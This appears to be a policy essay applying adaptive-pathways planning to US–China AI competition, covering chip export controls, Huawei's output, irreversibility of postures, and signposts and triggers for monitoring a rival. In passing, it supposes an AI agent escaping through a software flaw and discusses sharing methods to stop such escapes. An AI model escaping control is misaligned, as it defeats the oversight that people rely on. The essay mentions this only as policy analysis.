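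Water planning has a milder form of this problem. Farmers change their crops and countries upstream use more water, and Haasnoot and colleagues included both among the things to monitor, but farmers are not trying to make the plan fail. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* that pathway studies often take the view of a "social planner", a single agent acting for everyone's good. They want future work to cover several actors whose actions affect one another, and say such research is only beginning.

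Americans also disagree about what counts as failure, as the DeepSeek releases showed. Some would reject any objective based on the size of the American lead. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out the fourth posture whatever happens to the other three.

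Dutch policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague as well, and Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calculating the tipping points under several targets to show what each choice implies. The same method would work for AI. It would show whether the camps need different policies now or only later, though it would not settle their argument. For example, supporters of a race and supporters of a treaty could both want a better-funded CAISI, because a race requires knowing how large the lead is and a treaty requires people who can test for compliance.

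Despite these difficulties, Washington can still use much of the method, though few of its dates. It can decide in advance that a ban on H200s has stopped working once Chinese factories can supply equivalent chips in quantity, whatever the cause. It can also check which options each posture rules out and begin the slow preparations first. The Dutch review their map every six years, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and November 2026. Washington would have to redraw its map after every major Chinese move.

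Pathways also suit only problems in which a government can put the next policy in place faster than conditions change. Dutch planners have decades to prepare to raise a lake's water level. If AI takeoff lasted one year, a treaty that needed five years of preparation would be useless unless most of the work had already been done, and the government would have to depend on defences already in place.

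### Adaptive plans in practice

Planners have adopted the method widely, but there is much less evidence that they carry out their plans. In 2024 Haasnoot and colleagues examined 238 papers, 167 of which contained a case study, and concluded that governments had fully implemented few of the pathways they developed. Existing planning rules are mostly static, and officials hesitate to leave developers uncertain about what they may build. Developers also want quick profits, and politicians face short terms of office. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), which looks back on ten years of practice in New Zealand, also describes a gap between knowing about climate risks and acting on them in advance.

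Monitoring is another weak point. Only 18 of the papers identified indicators to watch, and 13 set values that would trigger the next action. The Netherlands has done better by backing its Delta Programme with a law, long-term funding and regular reviews. London, under its Thames Estuary plan, and New York also monitor for signals. American AI policy has no comparable arrangement, and a new president could drop any plan based on an executive order.

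US courts have rejected some adaptive water plans because the agencies were not specific enough about how they would meet their legal duties. An AI agency with a firm legal duty could face the same objection if its plan left the next step open. Naming the next policy and the condition for adopting it would be safer but would give up some flexibility.

People do not always use the flexibility they have. When planners for New Zealand's Hutt River offered a sequence of flood measures, residents asked for the largest one immediately because the money was available and might not be later. In another project, participants learned how uncertain sea-level rise was and used that uncertainty to justify a fixed solution. The residents' choice was reasonable, since a later option is worth little if nobody will pay for it. For the same reason, Washington should be wary of a pathways map that postpones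 verification and relies on a future Congress to fund it.

The 2024 review probably favors the method, because its lead author helped invent it and the sample came mainly from papers that cite three founding works. It found that planners had gained confidence and noticed options they had missed, but even this review could not show that their decisions turned out better than they would have otherwise.

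The review does not cover AI policy, and there appears to be no published pathway map for AI policy, let alone one for two rival governments. The closest work borrows the general idea. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends the principles of adaptive management from climate and environmental policy, and lists ways existing AI frameworks allow for change. For example, the US standards agency calls its AI risk framework a "living document", which permits revision but does not specify what would trigger it. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) recommends rules that governments can test and revise quickly. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, calls for regulation that remains effective under several possible courses of AI progress to 2030.

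*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further by suggesting numerical triggers, such as measures of market concentration, for shifts of power among governments, companies and AI systems. A regulator could use these to decide when to review a domestic rule, but they would be of little help in judging whether a chip ban still works. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) comes closest to pathway thinking. It treats AI policies as provisional, recommends planning from the start how to revise or withdraw them, and warns that early interventions can set a course that is hard to correct with later regulation.

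## Which competitive postures are hard to reverse

A pathway is useful only if a government can leave one policy for the next. A policy is locked in when leaving it has become much harder than it was when the government chose it, and sometimes the government can't leave it at all.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses an urn to explain how small early events can produce lock-in. The urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the second has a two in three chance of being red, and after two reds the chance of a third is three in four. Half of all trials therefore begin with three draws of the same colour, although neither colour starts with an advantage. Later draws hardly change the mix, so adding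 black balls early has more effect than adding them late.

Physical investment can lock in a competitive posture. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and has few other uses, so its owner will want to keep it running even if better chips become available from abroad. A rival's response can have the same effect, because lifting a chip ban does not remove the factories China built in reply. At home, companies lobby to keep policies they profit from, and leaders who have spent years calling a rival untrustworthy find it awkward to sign an agreement with it. The rival's response is probably the hardest of these to undo, because a government can compensate its own companies but cannot close another country's factories.

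Some decisions are hard to reverse, but not impossible. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming, which may grow back looking much the same but with different ecological features. Similarly, Washington can lift a chip ban but may not get the old market back. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because no amount of money would recover every copy.

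Whether a government should act now or wait depends partly on how easily it can reverse the policy. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a pollution policy that costs $2 billion. If the government can't recover any of the money, waiting ten years for better information is worth $87 million more than acting now. If it can recover 90 per cent by reversing the policy, acting now is worth $98 million more than waiting.

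### The value of waiting

Economists studied the value of keeping a choice open by asking whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year showed that an irreversible decision deserves extra caution when its benefits are uncertain and the planner can learn more by waiting. Quasi-option value is the value of what the planner learns by delaying.

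Suppose Washington is considering a posture it could not undo, such as merging the leading American AI laboratories into one government project. In this invented example, the merger is worth 10 if China is racing for superintelligence and −6 if it isn't, and the two are equally likely. Merging now is therefore worth 2 on average. Washington could instead wait a year, which would lower the payoff by 1, and find out whether China is racing. It would then merge the laboratories if China was racing and otherwise leave them alone, which is worth 0. Waiting therefore yields 9 or −1, an average of 4. The quasi-option value is 2, the difference between the average value of waiting and that of merging now, since merging now is better than never merging.

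A planner who compared only the averages, 2 for merging the laboratories and 0 for leaving them alone, would merge them at once. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake. He adds that information is valuable only if the planner can still act on it, and flexibility only if she expects to learn something. If a year's delay revealed nothing about China's intentions, Washington would face the same gamble and would have lost 1 by waiting.

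Now suppose that if China is racing, Washington finds out too late with probability p, perhaps because China is already too far ahead. Washington then gets −1 instead of 9. Since China is racing in half of all cases, the value of waiting falls to 4 − 5p, and waiting is better than committing only if p is below 0.4.

If p is above that value, delay is the choice Washington couldn't undo. Supporters of a race and of a pause can therefore both appeal to irreversibility, and they disagree partly about the size of p. The OECD chapter points out the same problem with global warming, since governments can't recover what they spend on preventing it and can't easily undo the warming that occurs while they wait. In Pindyck's model, halving the rate at which pollution disappears makes acting now $162 million better than waiting.

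Planners who can't agree on an exact value for p may still agree on whether it is above or below 0.4. The threshold also depends on how widely the outcomes vary. If the merger is worth either 14 or −10, committing still averages 2, but waiting is worth 6 − 7p, which is better until p reaches about 0.57. Washington can accept a greater risk of being late when the outcomes are further apart, because information is then more valuable.

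The value of p depends largely on how far a rival can get before anyone reacts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of AI companies that agree to limit their pace, finds that a company has more reason to break the agreement the longer its internal progress stays hidden, because it can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. A government that is slow to learn of its rival's progress should likewise assume a higher p.

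### China's drive for its own chips

In late 2024, Nvidia supplied the vast majority of the AI chips used by Chinese cloud companies. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites Jensen Huang as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero by May 2026. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

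Estimates of Huawei's output are also rising. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* gives about 1.5 million for 2026, citing a Wall Street Journal report. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) reports a plan for up to 1.6 million, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it counts dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips.

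These figures overstate what Chinese factories achieved in the first two years. In 2024 and 2025, Huawei drew on a stockpile of more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which it had obtained by getting around export controls. Its own supply chain now has to replace them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the SemiAnalysis estimates, identified the main bottleneck as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

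Huawei remains far behind Nvidia in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Bernstein, an investment research firm, put China's total AI compute at 14 per cent of America's in 2025, which presumably includes imported American chips.

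The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that export controls are working and that Huawei is falling further behind. It says the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the companies' published plans imply a seventeenfold gap by 2027. Huawei has since changed its plans. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. The earlier launch may narrow the gap in quality but does little to ease the shortage.

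All three sources of lock-in are present in China's chip drive. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their monthly output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Much of that capacity does not yet exist, so this part of the lock-in is still forming. Software is adding to the lock-in. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia. Each large developer that adapts its software to Huawei's chips makes it easier for the next to do the same.

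Politics may be the strongest reason competitive postures are hard to reverse. According to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned China's large AI users that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Chinese officials found the remark insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

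How far American controls caused this is disputed. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance. The controls have probably increased demand for Huawei's chips by removing its best competitor, while reducing supply by keeping advanced tools and memory out of China. Whether the controls seem to have worked can therefore depend on whether one looks at Huawei's orders or its output.

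Few orders followed the H200 licences, so relaxing the controls did not restore the market. This shows that the loss of the market was hard to reverse, but the controls may not have caused it, because Beijing might have favoured domestic suppliers anyway.

The United States still has some influence because Chinese demand for chips exceeds supply. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that production capacity would be the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 and would ease considerably in about five years. If he is right, an offer of American chips could still appeal to Beijing for the next few years, but much less so after about 2031.

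### Minerals and the case for quick reversal

Governments have reversed some competitive measures within weeks. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, which analysts widely saw as retaliation for President Biden's expanded chip controls. Beijing added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after President Trump's tariffs, and broadened them on 9 October.

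Trump and Xi then agreed on a truce in South Korea at the end of October. Beijing suspended the October controls within a month of imposing them, and the December 2024 ban after 11 months, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025). When the suspension of the ban was about to expire in November 2026, Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, even though Washington had just restricted remote access to AI chips, which China's Commerce Ministry said violated the two leaders' understandings, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

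Diplomacy can change just as fast. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent to welcome Trump at Shenzhen airport days after the new chip rule. American chip rules have also changed direction more than once since 2022. An optimist could conclude that lock-in is a minor worry.

These cases mostly show that governments can change rules and tone quickly. They show less about how easily governments can change the export-control systems and strategies behind them. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said Beijing had extended a suspension of its US-specific restrictions without abolishing its export-control system. Exporters still need licences, and the ban on sales to American military users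 still applies. Beijing could therefore restore the full ban as quickly as it suspended it. At the Shenzhen summit, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China.

American companies have good reason to prepare for another Chinese ban on gallium exports. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. The last ban caused shortages in the United States and led some companies to reroute shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Western governments are funding their own refineries, though Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) predicted that none would reach a useful scale within a year. Once they do, lifting a ban won't close them, and a new ban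 will do less damage. China's mineral controls may therefore strengthen American refining, much as American chip controls strengthened Huawei.

A measure that a government could drop in a day can still lead its rival to make investments that last for decades. A truce that lasts two months at a time gives nobody much reason to cancel those investments.

Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market is a better example for those who think competitive postures can be reversed. Chinese cloud companies depended heavily on this one foreign supplier and gave it up in about 18 months. They might be able to return just as fast, since DeepSeek publishes V4's weights in standard formats that also work with Nvidia's software. The main obstacle is Beijing's distrust of American supply, which may outlast any technical barriers.

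### A government AGI project

American strategists disagree about whether Washington should build AGI in a single national project. Sullivan and Feldman would consider doing so in one of their eight worlds, while Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea.

A national project could pool chips now split among competing companies and enforce one security standard. It could also slow down for safety without the risk of being overtaken by a domestic competitor. On the other hand, it would try fewer approaches at once, give spies a single target and put a very powerful technology under the control of a few officials.

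*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about AI development, finds that states often need to nationalise AI companies to compete directly with each other, because the companies are ahead in research. Nationalisation happened in a large minority of the games. This shows that players found it a natural move under pressure, but it is weak evidence about how real governments would behave.

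A national AGI project would be hard to undo. The US Army handed the Manhattan Project to a civilian agency in 1947, but the project's laboratory at Los Alamos still designs nuclear weapons. An AGI project would similarly give staff, contractors and members of Congress an interest in keeping it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and a classified project would probably worsen both problems. If Beijing started its own project in response, closing the American project would not end the Chinese one.

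Washington can nationalise the laboratories later but can't easily return them to private hands, which favours waiting if the chance of losing the good outcome in the meantime is small. Washington can reduce that chance by ensuring strict security at private laboratories, which would make it harder for China to steal the model weights while Washington is still deciding.

### Published weights and shared knowledge

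A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but once it publishes them, it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. Waiting therefore has a clear quasi-option value if testing might reveal a serious danger.

Waiting also has a downside, because companies elsewhere may build their products on Chinese open-weight models in the meantime. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from coordination, sunk costs and organisational routines. A company that has adapted its products to DeepSeek's models might not switch when a slightly better American model appears.

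A release is permanent, but its harm may fade. If open models really trail the frontier by about four months, other developers will soon publish something comparable. But a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon would remain dangerous until governments had a defence against that weapon, even if the model was outdated in other ways.

Cooperation can also be irreversible. Either government can stop sharing information within a day, but it cannot take back what the other has already learned. A report that an AI agent escaped through a particular software flaw loses most of its sensitivity once both countries have fixed the flaw, but a more efficient training method could help a rival for years.

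Shared knowledge cannot be taken back, which is sometimes an advantage. If Americans taught Chinese developers how to stop AI agents from escaping, the United States would be safer even if relations later broke down. In Pindyck's terms, this would be a sunk benefit, which a later change of policy would not take away, and that is a reason to act early. Officials would need to check each technique first, because a method for controlling an AI system may also make it more useful to an army.

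### What reversal would cost

The table grades seven postures. Most of the times are rough guesses, but the time for mineral bans reflects what Beijing did in 2025.

| Posture | Cost of reversal | Time needed | What would remain | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on advanced chips | Less bargaining power | Weeks to months | Chinese factories, and buyers wary of American suppliers | Easy to lift, hard to undo |
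| China's drive for its own chips | Idle factories and renewed dependence on imports | Five years or more | Engineers and chip designs | Hard |
| China's mineral bans | Less bargaining power | Weeks | New refineries abroad | Easy to lift, harder to undo each year |
| US government AGI project | Breaking up a merged organisation against its supporters' wishes | Two years or more | Any Chinese project begun in reply | Hard |
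| Publishing model weights | No payment would be enough | Never | Every downloaded copy | Irreversible, though the harm may fade |
| Sharing technical knowledge | Little to stop, but nothing recalls it | Days to stop | Whatever the rival learned | Irreversible |
| Slowing AI development | Little, if laboratories keep their staff and chips | Months | Any lead lost in the meantime | Depends on takeoff |

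The last grade depends on takeoff speed because a pause gives up a short lead, and a short lead is worth more when the technology is moving fast. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should therefore use a high value of p and see a pause as the riskier commitment, unless China pauses too, while someone who expects a slow takeoff should worry more about the factories, projects and grievances that a race would leave behind.

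## What makes a good signpost or trigger

A government needs good evidence before it adopts a policy it can't easily reverse, and needs it early enough to act. Adaptive planners therefore want a signal, an early warning that a policy may be approaching the tipping point at which it fails, as well as a signpost to watch and a trigger for action.

Researchers in New Zealand worked out a signpost, signal, trigger and tipping point for coastal flooding. Their signpost was how often the sea reached a given height when a storm coincided with a high tide. They set the tipping point at five floods in ten years of a size that now comes about once a century. Planners can't wait for floods that rare, so the researchers used smaller ones as warnings. The signal was five floods in ten years of a size that now has an 18 per cent chance of occurring in any year, and the trigger was five in ten years of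 a size that now has a 5 per cent chance. In the middle of their projections, the ten-year period began in 2030 for the signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the tipping point.

Small floods are common enough for planners to notice a change in their frequency, whereas one huge flood may be bad luck. Even so, the researchers had high confidence that the signal would precede the tipping point but only medium confidence that the trigger would. A lower trigger would be safer but might make a town move decades too soon. The values also did not transfer well to other coasts. In Zanzibar, where a small rise in sea level matters more, the signals were already occurring.

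For the ban on H200 chips, the signpost could be the number of equivalent chips Chinese factories make, and the tipping point could be the output that meets Chinese developers' needs. The signal could be the first Chinese chip to match the H200 in independent tests. To set the trigger, planners would work backwards from the tipping point. Suppose output doubles every six months, the output figures are three months old, and the next policy takes six months to prepare. If the trigger were half of what developers need, the policy would be ready three months too late, but a trigger at a quarter would leave three months to spare.

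### Criteria for choosing a signpost

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, drew five criteria from their work on the Dutch Delta Programme:

- Measurable: people can observe the signpost and its critical value.
- Timely: it changes early enough for the government to prepare a response.
- Reliable: it gives few false alarms and misses few real changes.
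- Convincing: the people who must act believe it.
- Institutionally connected: it bears on a decision that some organisation can take.

These criteria often conflict. Sea level gives an earlier and clearer signal than flood damage, which also depends on how much people have built near the water. But damage is more likely to persuade a minister. In AI, chip output is like sea level because it changes before the models do. The gap between American and Chinese models is closer to what politicians care about, so planners should watch it as well as chip output.

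How reliable a signal must be depends on the action it would trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a trend strong if chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time, and weak if chance would produce it nearer 25 per cent of the time. A weak signal can justify research or preparation. Building a large dike usually requires a strong one, unless construction takes so long that waiting is more dangerous. Planners will rarely be able to calculate such percentages for AI, because there are too few major models to establish a trend. They can still require less evidence for cheap steps than for expensive ones.

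Because the US and China are rivals, a sixth criterion is how easily the other side can fake or hide the sign. Beijing can easily add a sentence about AGI to a plan, but a decoy data centre that looked convincing from space would be expensive. Faking and hiding need separate checks. A Chinese company would struggle to fake a high score on a private American test, but it could hide its best model by not releasing it.

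### How far an alarm should change a belief

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that China is running a secret frontier AI programme. Their signpost raises an alarm 70 per cent of the time if the programme exists and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a real programme and produce 70 alarms. The other 900 would produce 90 false alarms. After an alarm, the probability that the programme exists is therefore 70 out of 160, or about 44 per cent.

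Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds. The odds start at 1 to 9. An alarm is seven times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't, so one alarm multiplies the odds by seven, to 7 to 9. A second, independent alarm raises them to 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. If the first signpost stays silent, the odds fall to a third of their starting value, 1 to 27, or about 3.6 per cent. If one signpost sounds and the other doesn't, the probability is about 21 per cent, roughly twice the starting figure.

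Detecting more real programmes does little to make an alarm more convincing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that international nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. If the AI signpost matched that, an alarm would raise the probability of a real programme to 50 per cent instead of 44. Cutting false alarms from 10 per cent to 2 instead, with detection unchanged, would raise it to about 80. Better detection is more useful for reassurance, because at a 90 per cent detection rate the absence of an alarm would lower the probability to about 1 per cent.

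All this assumes the signposts are independent, but a large commercial data centre could trigger both a satellite alarm and an electricity alarm without any secret programme. Suppose that, once the first alarm has sounded, the second follows 80 per cent of the time if there is a programme and 50 per cent if there isn't. The second alarm then raises the probability of a programme only from 44 to about 55 per cent. If both always sound together, the second adds no information. Press reports that repeat one analyst's estimate of Huawei's output should also count as one piece of evidence.

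A 44 per cent chance of a secret programme may justify a closer look but not a drastic step. In the earlier example, merging the American laboratories was worth 10 if China was racing and −6 if it wasn't. If a secret programme means that China is racing, merging after one alarm is worth about 1 on average. Waiting for a second independent signpost is worth about 1.7, even after subtracting 1 for the delay, because Washington would then merge the laboratories only if the second alarm sounded.

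Silence is less reassuring if the rival can suppress the alarm. If concealment cut the chance of detection from 70 to 20 per cent, silence would lower the probability only from 10 to 9 per cent. Some people treat silence as no reassurance at all. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Michael Kuiken, a member of a US congressional commission on China, as assuming that China's "best is behind the curtain" and saying Americans should assume so "at all times". That assumption may be a sensible reason to protect American laboratories, but no signpost could disprove it.

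### Six candidate signposts

The delays and grades in this table are rough judgements.

| Signpost | Assumption tested | Public source | Delay | False alarms | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gap | China cannot quickly close the American lead | CAISI and Epoch AI | Weeks to eight months after a release | Common on public tests, fewer on private ones | Easy to hide a model, hard to fake a private score |
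| Domestic chip output | Chinese factories cannot replace American chips | Analysts' estimates, company revenue | Three months to a year | Some, when old stock looks like new output | Moderate |
| Data-centre power | China lacks the compute for a frontier programme | Satellite images, permits, some electricity records | Months | Common | Hard for very large sites, easy for small ones |
| Large training runs | No Chinese developer is training a model at the frontier | Developers' technical reports | Months, or never | Few | Very easy, by not publishing |
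| Fall in publication or travel by researchers | Beijing has no secret programme | Journals, conference programmes | Six months to two years | Very common | Easy, by publishing on other subjects |
| State control of laboratories | Beijing is not directing a race | Official plans, budgets, appointments | Months to years | Common | Easy with documents, costly with real takeovers |

The benchmark gap is the most convincing of the six to politicians, but it doesn't show how much of China's progress is home-grown and how much comes from distilling American models. The problem extends beyond DeepSeek, since Mahmood (2026) told a congressional committee that all the major American AI companies have accused Chinese firms of distilling their models.

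Estimates of chip output are imprecise. The Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. Washington could not tell whether Huawei had reached a trigger of 100,000, because that number is within the estimated range. A trigger of 500,000 would be much more usable because it is well above the range.

Domestic chip output also understates how much compute China has, because it leaves out imported and smuggled chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine export controls. Domestic output is therefore a good test of whether Chinese factories can replace Nvidia, but a poor test of whether Chinese developers are short of chips.

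Power use can reveal large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2022. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw large, steady loads, so high power use doesn't prove that anyone is developing AI.

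Checking who owns the chips would provide more independent evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Ownership checks would also help if developers spread their training across many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies as a growing problem for methods that look for large sites. That report predicts that whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements will remain useful.

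Developers' reports of training runs are precise but incomplete. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, and CSIS notes that algorithmic trading firms often own data centres. The GPU-hours DeepSeek published for V3 are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power Liang could use.

Scientific papers are better at showing what Chinese researchers work on than at exposing a secret programme. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* proposes a "watchboard" for monitoring the field, with lists of indicators and keywords. CSET found active Chinese research on general AI in published studies, spread across many researchers but most concentrated around Beijing. A fall in these researchers' output could mean secrecy, but also a new employer, commercial caution or trouble getting visas. If a dozen specialists in one field stopped publishing and travelling at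 the same time, analysts would have reason to investigate further, though not to change policy.

State control is the hardest signpost to interpret. The Jamestown Foundation sees AGI as part of increasingly centralised party planning, while ChinaTalk sees a bottom-up movement. An order moving researchers or chips from several companies into one state project would be much stronger evidence of state control than another mention of AGI in a plan.

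Private benchmark results and chip output are the best two signposts to start with. They rest on largely different evidence, and together they help distinguish a China that copies American models from one that no longer needs American chips. Neither would reveal a secret programme early, so analysts would still need data on power use and chip ownership.

### Owners, responses and distorted measures

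Someone has to watch each signpost and know what to do when it reaches its trigger. The Delta Programme gave this work to a Signal Group of ten experts, which tracks signposts such as sea level, while regional programmes track others, such as how often the storm barriers close. If no one is named to watch a signpost, each department can assume that another is watching it, or dispute the figures when they are inconvenient.

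Officials often avoid setting exact triggers. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, interviewed organisations that manage or depend on the IJsselmeer, a lake in the Netherlands. One regional water authority's trigger was that the lake "frequently" fell short of the region's needs, but the authority did not define "frequently". A nature organisation would not accept any decline in species, but added that by the time anyone noticed one, it would be too late. Hermans and colleagues suggest that officials prefer vague targets because they leave room to manoeuvre. They recommend that experts set the technical values and politicians decide what is acceptable.

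For US–China strategy, CAISI could measure the benchmark gap and report it to the National Security Council, which would have to hold a review within, say, 30 days. Officials would prepare a separate option for each likely cause of CAISI's results beforehand, because a review achieves little without them. Someone outside the Commerce Department should check the results, since the department has a stake in them. Whether a trigger should bind the government to act is a separate question. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow when inspectors find a violation, so their detection methods would still need a policy for responding to one.

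Once people know that a measure has consequences, they have a reason to change the measure without changing what it stands for. This is often called Goodhart's law. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for replacements above a certain cost. Its engineers ordered parts separately to stay below the limit. This made repairs easier, but the many small orders cost more, and the rule no longer controlled spending as managers intended.

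If Washington announced that it would act on any training run above a certain size, a Chinese developer could split the work into smaller runs or report only the last one. An American department that wanted to avoid triggering a review could also choose tests on which Chinese models did badly.

Private tests chosen in advance, like those CAISI used on DeepSeek V4 Pro, make signposts harder to game. Planners can also use several signposts that a rival would have to manipulate in different ways, and replace one when people learn to game it. Replacements should be rare, because Hermans and colleagues warn that frequent changes make the people who supply the data tired and cynical. They also warn that a fixed list can cause its users to miss anything it leaves out, so planners should assign some analysts to look for developments that aren't on it.

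## Delayed and hidden evidence about a rival's programme

A rival's programme has usually advanced further by the time a signpost changes. Observation lag is the time between a change in the programme and its reliable detection. The government then needs more time to respond, while the rival keeps working.

### Where the time goes

The total delay has four parts. First, an event, such as a shipment of smuggled chips reaching China, leaves a trace, such as missing servers or a dealer's advertisement. Second, someone finds the trace and reports it. Third, analysts and officials argue about the report until they agree on what it means. Fourth, the government acts. The first three parts make up the observation lag.

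CNAS (2025) estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 AI chips to China during 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. By then, some of those shipments were more than a year old. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the 2024 figure at 169,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 66,000 to 440,000. After ten more months, the range was narrower but still wide. Criminal cases are also slow to make evidence public. Epoch notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on the server maker Supermicro's shipments to one customer and the indictment that made the allegations public. Action can take even longer, as when Washington restricted remote access 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

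The rival has most influence over the first part of the delay, because it can try to leave fewer traces. Washington has more control over the rest, because it can hire more analysts, agree in advance whose estimate it will use, and draft orders before it needs them.

### How delay distorts the lead

Suppose the true American lead is four months. American officials know what their own laboratories have now, but their evidence about China is six months old. The Chinese systems in that evidence were four months behind American systems at the time, and American laboratories have since advanced another six months. The lead therefore appears to be ten months.

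If Beijing's evidence about the United States is also six months old, Chinese officials will compare their current systems with the American ones of six months ago and wrongly conclude that China is two months ahead. Both governments could then believe they were ahead, and neither would see much reason to accept a tie.

Comparing only released models avoids this error but introduces another, because laboratories in both countries keep new models private for a while before releasing them. If American laboratories waited three months and Chinese laboratories waited one, the gap between released models would be two months shorter than the real lead. If Chinese laboratories waited longer than American ones, the gap would be longer than the real lead. CAISI's eight-month estimate has this limitation because it compares release dates.

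### Setting the trigger early enough

Planners can allow for delay by acting at a lower value. Suppose the quantity they watch doubles every *d* months, and *D* is the total delay in months, from a change in the rival's programme to an American policy taking effect. The quantity doubles *D*/*d* times during the delay, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*d*). For the policy to be in place when the quantity reaches its tipping value, planners must start no later than this reading:

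trigger = tipping value × 2^(−*D*/*d*)

A quantity that doubles every four months will double three times during a 12-month delay, so the trigger must be one-eighth of the tipping value. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger can be about 30 per cent. In the earlier example of Chinese chip output, a nine-month delay and a six-month doubling time give 35 per cent, which is why a trigger at half of the tipping value was too late and one at a quarter left time to spare.

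Smuggling is a real example. Epoch's median estimates are that smugglers moved computing power equivalent to about 159,000 Nvidia H100 chips to China in 2024, and that the total reached about 660,000 by the end of 2025, doubling roughly every six months. If Washington had wanted a response in place before the total reached 660,000, and the whole process had taken a year, the trigger would have been about 165,000. Smugglers had nearly reached that level by the end of 2024. CNAS published its estimate for that year in June 2025, which would have left about six months to agree on the figure and respond.

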